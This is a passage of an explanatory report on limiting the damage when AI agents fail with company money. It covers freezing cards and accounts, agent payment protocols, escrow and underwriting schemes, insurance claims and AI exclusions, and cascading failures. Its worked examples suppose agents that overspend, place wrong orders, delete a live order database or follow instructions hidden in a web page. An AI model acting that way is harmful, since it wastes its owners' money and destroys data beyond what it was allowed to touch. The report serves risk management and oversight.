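The banks pass the money to the supplier at settlement, usually a day or more later. By then a freeze can no longer stop the payment, and the company needs a refund. If the supplier refuses, the company can dispute the payment through its bank, often up to several months later. But it needs a reason the card network accepts, such as goods that never arrived. Its case is weak if the agent had permission to buy and the supplier delivered what the agent ordered.

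By the time staff freeze the card after 18 minutes, the purchasing agent has already obtained 36 authorisations worth $14,400. The freeze prevents further authorisations, but to get any of the $14,400 back, staff have to contact suppliers, ideally before the goods ship. They should therefore start calling at the same time as they freeze the card.

### Instant transfers and blockchain payments

An instant bank transfer has no comparable gap between approval and payment. Once the bank accepts the agent's order, the recipient has the money within seconds, and EU rules set a limit of ten seconds for instant transfers in euros. A freeze therefore stops only the orders that the bank hasn't yet accepted. The sending bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient usually has to agree.

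A company can restore the gap by having its bank hold payments before sending them. With a ten-minute hold, payments for the purchasing agent's last 20 orders, worth $8,000, would still be on hold when staff stepped in after 18 minutes, but the bank would already have sent the other 16, worth $6,400. The hold also delays every legitimate payment by ten minutes, so the company might apply it only to new recipients.

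An agent makes a blockchain payment by signing a transaction with a private key and broadcasting it to the network. Computers on the network then add the transaction to a block, which takes as little as 12 seconds on Ethereum. Until then, the wallet's owner can try to replace the payment with another transaction that has the same sequence number and a higher fee. Afterwards, no bank or administrator can reverse the payment.

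Nobody can revoke a crypto wallet's private key, so in practice, freezing a wallet means moving the remaining funds to one the agent can't use before the agent spends them. A wallet controlled by a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, can have a daily limit or a pause button, but only if someone built it in beforehand. The issuers of some dollar-linked coins can also freeze coins at the recipient's address, which keeps the recipient from spending them but doesn't automatically return them.

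### Credit lines and supplier credit

An agent with access to a company's credit line can lose money the company doesn't yet have. If the company has drawn $35,000 of a $100,000 line, the agent can still draw $65,000. Cutting the limit to $35,000 blocks new draws, but the company still owes the $35,000 and any interest. If the lender had already accepted another $8,000 draw when the cut took effect, the debt would rise to $43,000.

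If the credit line is revolving, cutting the limit to the current balance still lets the agent borrow again after the company makes a repayment. For example, if the company owes $35,000 under a new limit of $35,000 and repays $10,000, the agent can draw another $10,000. Blocking new draws altogether, or lowering the limit with each repayment, is safer.

The contract determines whether a lender can cut off an agent's credit on its own initiative. The lender can generally refuse further draws on an uncommitted line at any time, but on a committed line it can usually refuse only for reasons listed in the contract, such as a missed payment. A malfunctioning agent is unlikely to be one of those reasons unless the parties specifically add it. A borrower that spots the failure first can tell the lender to reject any request from the agent's login, without waiting for the lender to find a reason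 to refuse.

A lender can reduce a credit line before notifying the borrower. Regulation B, a US fair-lending rule, generally gives the lender 30 days after the reduction to notify a consumer or small business. EU consumer rules require notice beforehand where possible and otherwise immediately afterwards. A company that checks its available credit once a week could therefore find out about a reduction when one of its payments fails.

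Supplier credit is easy to overlook because no money moves when the agent orders. If the purchasing agent buys on 30-day terms, its 36 orders create $14,400 of debt. Freezing the bank line doesn't cancel those orders, and it may leave the company unable to pay for them. Staff need to tell the supplier to reject new orders from the agent and cancel existing ones that haven't shipped. The supplier may also limit the account's credit. With a $10,000 limit and no other debt on the account, the supplier would refuse the 26th order.

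### Limits in the agent payment schemes

Google, Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have each published a scheme that lets an agent pay within set limits. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login standards, will continue the standardisation work. AP2 relies on mandates, which Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes as signed digital records of what a user has authorised. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed one approves a specific payment.

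Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), still a draft, links signed permissions from the card provider to the user and then to the agent. Visa's purchase intent carries spending limits and merchant preferences, according to documentation from CyberSource, Visa's payment-software business. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a shared payment token, available only in private preview, that lets one seller charge a buyer's card without seeing its number.

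| Scheme | Limit on amount | Limit on seller | Expiry | Check before payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Range per payment, with an optional total budget | List of allowed payees | As short as the task allows | Credential provider and, where involved, card network |
| Visa | Threshold above which a payment should fail | Merchant preferences | End time for each mandate | Visa's network, before the bank's approval |
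| Mastercard | Amount range | Approved merchants and payees | 24 hours to 30 days for the user's permission; about 5 minutes for the final credential | Payment network and merchant |
| Stripe | Maximum per token | One seller | Set for each token | Stripe, when the seller tries to charge |

The entry on Visa's check comes from a Visa executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. He says Visa loads the user's instruction into its network and sends the transaction to the bank only if everything matches. Visa sells this service, and his description doesn't include how often the check fails.

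AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, to check the proposed payment against all the user's payment conditions before releasing anything the agent can pay with. Deterministic code must perform this check, even if a language model handles the rest of the provider's communication. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, which is also a good assumption for an agent that is malfunctioning.

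#### What passes the checks

The schemes can enforce an amount or a payee much more reliably than they can detect a purchase that makes no sense. Under Mastercard's draft, software verifies the amount, payee and merchant, but not the product name, brand, colour or size, which are included only for information. A $400 order for the wrong product from an approved supplier would therefore pass.

The total budget matters more in this case than the cap on each payment. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the budget limits total spending under the mandate and is checked before a payment is committed. With a $3,000 budget and $2,400 spent, only one more $400 order should pass. But if two such orders arrive together and the verifier checks both against the $2,400 total, both pass and spending reaches $3,200. To prevent this, the verifier has to reserve each amount as it checks it.

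AP2 is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, so 20,000 means $200, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A company that confuses the two could set a cap a hundred times too high. Companies should test the cap with a payment that it ought to block.

Stripe's cap applies to a single token, and the agent creates the tokens and sets their limits. If the purchasing agent can issue a new $400 token for each order, 36 tokens would allow the same $14,400 in spending. The company running the agent therefore needs a limit on the tokens' total value that the agent can't change. Visa offers something closer to this for ordinary company cards, with rules on spending, merchant category, location, channel and business hours.

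#### Expiry and early cancellation

Expiry limits how long a forgotten permission remains dangerous, but it can be too slow for an emergency. One of AP2's example mandates lasts an hour, in which the purchasing agent could place 120 orders if nothing else stopped it. The example token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lasts 24 hours. Mastercard's final credential lasts about five minutes, but that could still leave ten recent $400 payments usable after the agent stops.

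Stripe offers the clearest way to stop payments early. The agent can revoke a payment token at any time, and the seller can't create a payment with it afterwards. Stripe notifies both sides, and the token's record shows how much the seller has already captured, so staff can quickly work out what to recover. Staff shouldn't rely on the failing agent to revoke the token, though, so they need their own access to the Stripe account.

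Revoking the token also matters when the agent is no longer running, because the token can still be charged. Lago, a billing company, explains that its software can automatically charge a customer's next invoice to a token. Stripe rejects the charge if the token has expired or reached its limit, but shutting down the agent does not affect the token.

Cancelling a purchase intent with Visa takes more preparation. Visa's *Cancel a Purchase Intent*, which covers a pilot service, requires evidence that the cardholder has verified their identity, and its example uses a passkey stored on a device. This keeps strangers from cancelling someone's purchases, but it could also delay an on-call engineer if the company card is in the name of a colleague who is asleep. The engineer would then have to ask the bank to block the card or, if the bank allows it, only the separate token that Visa issues for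 an agent's use.

AP2's payment specification gives no procedure for withdrawing an open mandate before it expires. BIAN, a banking standards group, made a similar criticism of AP2 version 0.1 in its *Agent Governance Protocol*, saying that removing an agent required a manual update at every payment processor. BIAN was promoting its own protocol as the remedy, and AP2 version 0.2 has since replaced version 0.1. Without a common way to withdraw a mandate, an operator has to stop the card or have the credential provider refuse further requests.

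AP2 prohibits an agent from reusing an open mandate for another purchase unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. A failing agent may ignore this rule, so the credential provider should keep its own record of each mandate's use. The specification does not cover delegating a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so it is unclear how a freeze on the first agent would reach the second.

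### The Agentic Risk Standard

A spending cap limits losses but does not repay them. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines control over payments with a promise of compensation. Two of the paper's authors work at t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code.

The standard separates the fee for an agent's work from the money the agent needs to do it. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator has checked the result. The agent's provider gets the fee if the work passes, and the customer gets a refund if it fails. Escrow is enough for a task such as making slides, where the customer risks only the fee.

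When an agent has to spend the customer's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter can agree to repay covered losses up to a limit in return for a premium. The underwriter can also require the agent's provider to post collateral, which the provider forfeits if a covered failure occurs.

In the paper's example, a customer called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The provider's fee is $2, the premium is $0.20, and the provider posts $1 of collateral. If the agent loses the whole $10 in a covered failure and the coverage limit is high enough, Andy gets back his $10 and the $2 fee. The $1 of collateral reduces the underwriter's loss to $9, less the premium it collected. If the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead, but he bears the full risk.

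In an emergency, it is best to stop the job before the standard releases Andy's $10. Cancelling before the release unlocks the collateral, and the agreement determines whether he gets the premium back. The standard has no step for recalling the money once it is released. Evaluation begins only after the provider's agent submits evidence of what it did, so an operator that has shut the agent down may need another way to supply that evidence.

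The underlying payment system also matters. Hua and colleagues point out that x402, a web payment protocol, can carry the transfers but can't hold money in escrow, so a separate vault has to do that. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a clearing layer that would issue instructions to release or refund a fee, take the collateral or pay a claim.

#### How the simulation worked

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which the average chance of failure was 15%. They chose the numbers to test the mechanism and didn't calibrate them to real transactions. The underwriter estimated each job's risk and used it to set the collateral and premium:

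collateral = s × money at risk

premium = estimated chance of failure × (1 − s) × money at risk × (1 + mark-up)

Here s is a share between 0 and 1 that rises steeply around a chosen level of risk. For a $1,000 job with an estimated 20% chance of failure, s might be 0.5. The collateral is then $500, which leaves the underwriter exposed to the other $500. Its expected loss is 20% of that, or $100, so with a 30% mark-up it charges $130.

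A simulated customer bought cover if they expected to lose more than the premium. Providers agreed to post collateral 90% of the time when the amount was negligible and 10% of the time when it equalled the money at risk. When a provider refused, the customer went ahead without cover half the time.

#### What the simulation found

With perfect risk estimates and no mark-up, customers chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average losses fell by 61%. When the mark-up doubled the premium, they chose cover for 12.6% of jobs, and their average losses fell by 24%. These reductions don't account for the premiums customers paid, so their overall savings were smaller.

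In the run without a mark-up, the underwriter finished with a balance of −1,412. The paper concludes that the underwriter needs a mark-up to survive rare large losses. That is reasonable business advice, but the result is weak evidence for it. If the estimates are perfect, a premium without a mark-up by definition breaks even on average, so a modest loss in one run could be chance.

Customers' losses fell most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter badly underestimated the risk. At the extreme, it missed every real danger, charged nothing for cover and ended with a balance of −67,483. The simulation still counts every covered customer as fully repaid, but a real underwriter in that position probably couldn't repay them all. Cheap cover would then fail just when many agents went wrong together.

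Collateral also prevented some failures by discouraging risky jobs. Failures fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the mark-up. But the simulation doesn't count the value of good jobs lost when a provider refused to post collateral. The results for inaccurate underwriters are also inconsistent. The paper gives about 19% as the highest reduction in failures, then reports 40% to 42% for other settings.

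#### Harms it leaves out

The standard works best for losses with a clear price, such as an unauthorised transfer or a failed trade. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that false information, bias, defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm have no agreed monetary measure. In the simulation, a failure costs exactly the money entrusted to the agent. If the purchasing agent orders the wrong parts and a factory halts, the lost production could cost far more than the orders, but the underwriter would owe only what the agreement covers.

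### When the freeze does harm

Freezing an account stops everyone's payments from it. Suppose that at 4 p.m. a company has $90,000 in the account its purchasing agent uses, and the agent is spending $800 a minute. A full freeze protects the remaining money, but $70,000 in wages is due at 5 p.m. and a $12,000 loan payment is due that evening. If the freeze blocks both payments, employees go without pay and the company may be in default. Other lenders may then be able to demand early repayment, because some loan contracts allow this when the borrower defaults on a different loan.

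The bank can exempt wages and loan payments if the company has arranged the exemption beforehand. The exemption should cover specific recipients and amounts, taken from a list the agent can't edit. If it covers any payment labelled "payroll", an agent that can change the payroll file can send the wages to the wrong people. Taxes and payments for essential services may deserve the same treatment.

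Lowering an agent's spending limit is another way to keep some work going. If an agent buys fuel for delivery drivers, staff could reduce its daily limit from $10,000 to $1,000 while they investigate. It could then place at most two wrong $400 orders that day, and drivers could still get some fuel. This makes sense while staff are unsure whether the alarm is right, but once they know that every payment is wrong, they should cut the limit to zero.

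Giving each agent its own account makes a freeze much less disruptive. If ten agents have $5,000 each, staff can freeze one account and leave the other nine agents working. They also have to stop automatic transfers into the frozen account. The total at risk is still $50,000 if all ten agents fail together, so the company may also need a limit for the whole fleet.

Trading is harder because a frozen payment can increase the loss. If a trading agent's money is frozen after it buys shares but before it hedges them, the bank is as exposed as it was when the agent was terminated in the earlier example. A freeze can also block collateral the bank owes its broker, and the broker may then sell the bank's positions at a bad price. Trading firms set credit limits and halts in advance partly for this reason, and they should keep a separate route for trades that reduce risk.

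Before lifting a freeze, staff should clear any pending retries, or the company could pay for the same order twice. Payment software often retries a declined payment, and an agent may place the same order again because the first attempt failed.

### Who bears the loss on earlier payments

The company that gave the agent permission to spend usually bears the loss first. A supplier that filled a genuine order has done what it promised, and the bank has followed a valid instruction. The company can then try to recover money from the supplier, the agent's vendor, an underwriter or an insurer, depending on its contracts with them.

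Consumers have more protection, but it may not cover a mistake by an agent they chose to use. Regulation E doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if it was made by a person the consumer gave access to, unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. The rule refers to a person, and how it applies to AI agents is unsettled. Consumers have good reason to tell the bank as soon as an agent goes wrong, because payments made after that notice are easier to challenge.

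The agent payment schemes leave much of this open. The Visa executive quoted by PYMNTS says consumers keep all their Visa card protections when an agent pays. That is reassuring if a card is stolen, but it doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing within its limits. Mastercard's draft lists ambiguous liability among the problems with agent payments and puts dispute resolution outside its scope. AP2 also puts the details of resolving disputes outside its scope.

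AP2 and Mastercard do provide better evidence. A signed mandate can show that an agent paid $900 when the user had allowed only $500, which would help the user. If the agent instead paid $400 for the wrong part, the mandate would help the supplier by showing that the payment was within the user's permission.

Payments made after a freeze is requested but before it takes effect are the most likely to cause a dispute. If a company asks its bank to block a purchasing agent at 2:05 p.m. and the block takes effect at 2:20, the agent can spend another $12,000 in those 15 minutes. The contract should say who bears that loss and how quickly the bank must act. Staff should record the time of the request and get the bank to confirm it in writing.

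## Calling on insurance: policy terms and claims

When an agent fails, a company's staff have to stop it themselves, but an insurer can put the company in touch with lawyers, investigators and sometimes technicians within hours. The insurer usually pays weeks or months later, once it has checked that the policy covers the loss.

### Steps in a claim

A claim usually has seven steps, some of which overlap.

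1. Notify the insurer, through its hotline or in writing as the policy requires. Late notice can cost the company its cover.
2. Establish the trigger, which is the kind of event the policy covers. For a cyber policy this may be unauthorised access to a computer system.
3. Obtain the insurer's consent before hiring lawyers or contractors or settling with a customer.
4. Engage responders, normally from a panel of firms the insurer has approved.
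5. Preserve the agent's logs, instructions and other evidence.
6. Prove the loss with invoices, accounts and records of lost sales.
7. Receive payment, minus the company's own share.

Staff shouldn't wait for the insurer's consent before revoking a key or shutting down the agent. Those steps cost little, and policies commonly require the policyholder to take reasonable measures to limit a loss.

Coalition, a cyber insurer, says many businesses hesitate to report a problem because they want to investigate it alone and avoid a claim. It also says it clawed back $31 million in payments for policyholders in 2024. Its example is a transfer to a criminal's account after a deepfake video call. Such a transfer is easier to reverse than a payment to an honest supplier for a genuine order placed by a failing agent.

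### Help within hours

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of how insurers could respond to agent failures. Four of its authors, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells standards, audits and liability cover for agents, according to Fortune (2025). The others include insurers, brokers, academics and employees of AI companies, and don't necessarily endorse every claim in the report.

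Trout and colleagues start from cyber insurance. After a breach, the policyholder calls a 24-hour hotline and the insurer activates its panel. A lawyer known as a breach coach brings in investigators and public relations advisers at rates the insurer has already negotiated. Much of this would also apply when an agent leaks data or defames someone, because the legal and public consequences are familiar.

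Containment is the weak part, because someone has to identify the failure while it is happening and then isolate the agent or return it to a safe state, which breach coaches don't do. Trout and colleagues call the technical capability "nascent" and urge insurers to set up panels of AI specialists in advance. Their admission is credible because their employers want to expand this market. A company that expects its insurer to help with containment should find out beforehand whether anyone on the panel has ever isolated a running agent.

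Some AI-related insurance already includes response services, but for problems other than failing agents. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes deepfake cover that includes forensic analysis, legal help with removing the fake and advice on crisis communications, none of which would stop a failing purchasing agent from placing orders.

### Proving what the agent did

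Investigators then have to establish what happened and whether the policy covers it. They need the agent's inputs and outputs, its tool calls and the versions of its software. Without these records, Trout and colleagues warn, the claims adjuster, who assesses the loss for the insurer, has little evidence beyond the policyholder's account. Even good records may be incomplete. For example, if a hidden instruction on a web page misled the agent, the site's owner may have changed or deleted the page before investigators see it.

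Trout and colleagues want investigations to cover the system's design, the conditions that set off the failure and the agent's errors of observation, reasoning or action. Investigators should also examine management decisions, they argue, such as whether staff ignored warnings from earlier tests. They doubt that examining a model's internal workings will soon help settle claims, because the methods are immature and developers would have to give outsiders extensive access.

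A full investigation would cost more than many claims are worth. For major claims, the report recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured account of the incident as a condition of settlement. That would help insurers learn from failures, but it could delay payment to a company that is short of cash.

### How policy terms determine the payment

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as lost income and the cost of restoring data. Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to others, and usually the cost of defending against their claims.

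Liability policies also differ in timing. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens while it is in force, even if the victim claims years later. A claims-made policy covers claims first made while it is in force. The *AFB A&E Media Tech® Insurance Policy* (2016), a specimen policy for architects, engineers and technology services, adds the condition that the policyholder report the claim in writing according to the policy's terms.

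The timing of a report matters when insurers are changing their wording. Suppose an agent harms a customer in November, and the company's claims-made policy ends on 31 December. The new policy excludes AI, and the customer first complains in February. The old policy has expired and the new one won't pay. Many claims-made policies let a company report circumstances that could lead to a claim, which ties any resulting claim to the policy in force at the time of the report. The company should therefore report the failure in December, even if nobody has complained yet.

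Several other terms reduce the payment. The deductible is the part of a loss that the company pays itself. The insurer also doesn't replace income lost during the waiting period, which is a number of hours at the start of an outage. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and a sub-limit is a lower cap on one kind of loss. In the *AFB A&E Media Tech® Insurance Policy*, legal defence costs also count toward the limit, so a long lawsuit can leave less for the victims.

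Some policies also pay the reasonable costs of reducing a loss. Marine insurers have long done this under "sue and labour" clauses, which reimburse a shipowner for trying to save an insured ship.

#### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent that manages stock for an online wholesaler deletes the live order database. The shop stays closed for 30 hours, and would have stayed closed for 50 if the company had not rented a temporary order system for $10,000. The company loses $4,000 of income for each hour it is closed. Its policy expressly covers mistakes by AI agents, with a $25,000 deductible, a 12-hour waiting period and a $250,000 sub-limit for AI losses.

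| Cost | Total | Amount the policy covers before the deductible and sub-limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved technicians to restore the database | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| A contractor the company hired without consent | $15,000 | $0 |
| Temporary order system | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Lost income | $120,000 | $72,000, for the last 18 hours |
| Customers' claims and legal defence | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Better safeguards for the agent | $20,000 | $0 |
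| Total | $425,000 | $342,000 |

The deductible reduces the $342,000 to $317,000, and the sub-limit reduces that to $250,000, which the insurer pays. The company pays the other $175,000. Without the temporary system, the company would have paid $245,000, and the insurer would still have paid $250,000. As long as a loss exceeds the limit, the company gets the whole benefit of reducing it.

The technicians might start work on the first day, but the insurer could take months to agree on the amount of lost income, and customers' lawsuits could last for years. The company therefore needs enough cash or credit to pay its bills in the meantime. The earlier purchasing agent example would not test the policy, because the residual loss of $6,400 is well below the deductible.

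### Silent cover

The wholesaler's policy mentions mistakes by agents, but most policies don't. Companies with older policies have to rely on silent cover, where the wording neither includes nor excludes losses caused by AI. Trout and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was silent as of March 2026. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies were still silent and that this could lead to disputed claims.

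If the agent that deleted the database used permissions the company had given it, nobody broke in, and the insurer can argue that there was no cyberattack. Some cyber policies also cover accidental outages. If the agent followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document, the company's case is better but still uncertain. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether such an attack counts as unauthorised access.

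National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* says insurers could also argue that the company deployed the AI intentionally, so the injury was not an accidental "occurrence", or that a cyber policy covers cyber incidents but not a model's poor output. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), by contrast, argues that many traditional policies should cover AI losses. For example, cyber or property insurance may cover lost income when a logistics platform fails. Both can be right, because a company with a good claim can still spend years arguing about it.

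Silent cover for cyberattacks led to a long dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance after the NotPetya attack of 2017, and the insurers invoked an exclusion for acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the last of the insurers settled in January 2024. Merck was large enough to wait more than six years, but a small business might not have been able to.

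One agent failure can also fall under several policies. The insurer Chubb, in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, advises companies to rehearse claims across all their policies. In a real emergency, the safest course is to notify every insurer whose policy might apply. A company that notifies only its cyber insurer may learn months later, possibly after the deadline, that it should have notified its professional liability insurer.

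### The new AI exclusions

Insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to policies that previously did not mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another applies only to personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

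By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This count overstates how much cover insurers have withdrawn. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that an insurer must file an exclusion before using it but may never use it, and several insurers say they have no current plans to. A filing does allow an insurer to withdraw cover at the next renewal, perhaps with little warning. Even widespread use of these exclusions would make little difference in the purchasing agent's case, because general liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, and wrong orders cause neither.

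Other kinds of policy have broader exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes one from Hamilton Select that applies to generative AI used by the policyholder, and an "absolute" one from Berkley that applies to AI used "by any person or entity". The Berkley exclusion could exclude a claim that arose because a supplier's agent failed, even if the policyholder used no AI.

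*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to Lloyd's insurers, reproduces an absolute exclusion that removes cover for claims alleging a breach of any duty concerning the "containment of Artificial Intelligence". If a customer sues because the company took too long to stop its agent, the insurer can refuse to pay. The exclusion also applies to claims arising from demands that the company investigate, contain or respond to AI risks, so the company may not be covered even when a regulator orders it to act.

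Such wide wording can cause trouble for insurers too. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, says broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Courts generally interpret ambiguous terms against the insurer that wrote them, and a policyholder's lawyers could argue that a definition of AI that includes predictive text is ambiguous. But a company with a failing agent can't rely on winning that argument when it plans its finances.

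### Affirmative cover

Affirmative cover expressly includes losses caused by AI. Some insurers add it to existing policies. Coalition (2024) widened the definition of a security failure in its cyber policies to include one caused by AI. Delaney (2025) reported that Hiscox added an AI clause to its professional indemnity cover for technology firms. The clause applies when AI that a firm uses on a client's contract goes wrong.

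Others sell separate AI policies. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* lists "AI Agent Mistakes" among its sample areas of cover, including incorrect decisions that cause damage. But that entry covers legal claims, and the others also concern harm to others or regulatory action, so the loss from a purchasing agent that wasted its owner's money would probably fall outside these areas. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million, and Munich Re up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

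Some of these policies also restrict the technology they cover. Bloomberg Law describes policies that apply only to a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems the policyholder can't explain. If the developer withdraws the declared model in an emergency and the harness switches to a backup, the company could lose cover because the backup may not be on the schedule. A company should get its fallback models listed before it needs them.

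Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently classified each combination as covered, silent, excluded or not publicly addressed. They counted a threat as covered if the insurer's public description named it, even when they hadn't seen the contract. The results are therefore an upper limit on affirmative cover and don't show which claims insurers would pay.

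Documented insurance payments for an agent's mistake are hard to find, and the best-known example is hypothetical. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Begin Covering AI Mishap-Related Losses*. An insurer and a customer could disagree about whether that condition was met, because a chatbot that makes a few mistakes may be performing as expected. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, has announced a policy that covers them, but this doesn't show how the insurer would handle a claim. With so little record of payments, the case for affirmative cover depends for now on the wording of the policies.

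### When many policyholders fail at once

Insurers can afford to pay large claims because most of their customers don't have a loss in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If instead there is a 1% chance each year that one faulty model causes a total loss at all 1,000 companies, the average annual cost is still $10 million, but a year when that happens costs $1 billion.

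Trout and colleagues consider this a serious danger because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market. They describe the figure as a share of deployments in their summary, but in the body of the report they describe it as a share of enterprise access to models through APIs, which is narrower. They also note that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider, which gives some protection. Backups work well for outages but are less reliable when the models share a vulnerability or when the first model has already done the damage.

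Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, contrasts this with thousands of simultaneous claims from a faulty model, which he considers impossible to price.

#### How insurers limit their exposure

An aggregate limit is the most an insurer will pay on one policy for all claims in a period. If a company has a $1 million aggregate limit and uses $700,000 of it in March, only $300,000 remains for the rest of the year. The limit protects the insurer against heavy claims from one customer, but not against 1,000 customers claiming at once.

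Aggregation clauses determine which losses count as a single event. Suppose an agent gives 500 customers the same wrong advice, each loses $2,000, and the policy has a $25,000 deductible per claim. If these are 500 separate claims, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they are one claim for $1 million, the insurer pays $975,000, provided the limit is high enough. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, insurers disputed whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify what links losses into a single event, for example whether errors from one bad dataset count together.

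They also recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream models for now. To enforce this, an adjuster would have to show that the model was to blame and not the policyholder's own software, perhaps by running the same prompts on the model without that software. The exclusion makes sense for the insurer, but it removes cover for the failure that a policyholder is least able to prevent or repair. The exclusion might also apply to income lost because a developer or government shut down a faulty model.

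Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own losses, spreads a large claim over more companies. But a reinsurer may cover many insurers whose customers use the same models, so one failure can lead to claims from several of those insurers. If claims exceed the money available, cover can fail when policyholders need it, as with the underwriter that misjudged risk in the Agentic Risk Standard's simulation.

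#### Public backstops

For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues propose several sources of money, including a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers and bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs. They expect private markets to be able to cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain. For losses beyond that, they look to governments and cite the US system for nuclear accidents, in which ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for losses above that.

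A backstop could keep insurers in the market after a disaster. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks, some construction projects stopped because lenders required it. But the federal terrorism insurance programme that followed is a subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it made policyholders less careful. An AI scheme that charged developers for the guarantee would reduce that problem. In the first hours of an emergency, though, the scheme would do nothing except perhaps reassure creditors.

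### Whether insurance reduces harm

Insurers have a financial reason to demand precautions. They can require logs, tested shutdown procedures and regular audits, and charge careless companies more. AIUC's standard, for example, requires quarterly performance tests. But insurance can make companies less careful, because they have less to lose from a failure if they expect to be repaid. Economists call this moral hazard. Deductibles reduce it by leaving part of the loss with the company.

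Trout and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence from cyber insurance that insurers reduce losses. The first is the difference in insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums spent on claims and related costs. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the best-performing quartile consistently had loss ratios more than 20% lower than the market's, and 29% lower on average. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged.

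This is weak evidence. The chart ranks insurers by their loss ratios, so the best quarter of them would do better than average even if the differences were pure luck. An insurer can also lower its ratio by raising prices or turning away risky customers, and neither makes customers safer.

The other evidence is a survey of German businesses, in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns actual losses. But careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance, and insurers may refuse careless ones, so the survey doesn't show how much of the difference insurance caused.

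Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance improves security. One reason is that it can encourage crime, because attackers may demand more from a victim whose insurer will pay. That matters less when an agent fails by accident. A more relevant problem is that lawyers may withhold an investigation's findings for fear that they will help someone sue. This limits the company's liability, but other companies running the same agent don't learn how to prevent the failure.

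The conditions in a policy are useful only if the insurer checks that the policyholder meets them. Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. Even a company that truthfully reports having a shutdown procedure may never have tried it. If the insurer asked for a timed rehearsal, both it and the company would learn much more about how well the procedure works.

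## How far harm spreads and where it can be cut: theory and simulation

Shutting down an agent, freezing its money and insuring the loss all become harder when one failure sets off others. The simplest way to estimate how many others is a branching model, in which each failure causes m further failures on average. The first failure causes m more, each of those causes another m, and so on. As long as m is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

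1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

If m, the average number of further failures each failure directly causes, is 0.8, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 5, including itself. Halving m to 0.4 reduces the total to about 1.7, so the expected number of knock-on failures falls from 4 to about 0.7.

A cut can still help after harm has begun to spread. If m is 0.8 and staff lower it to 0.4 only after the first round of spread, the expected total is about 2.3, less than half of what it would have been without the cut.

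When m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and failures can keep spreading until no reachable agents are left. If m is 2 and each round takes five minutes, 15 agents have failed after 15 minutes and 127 after half an hour. Delay then causes far greater losses than the loss sum indicates.

### How segments lower m
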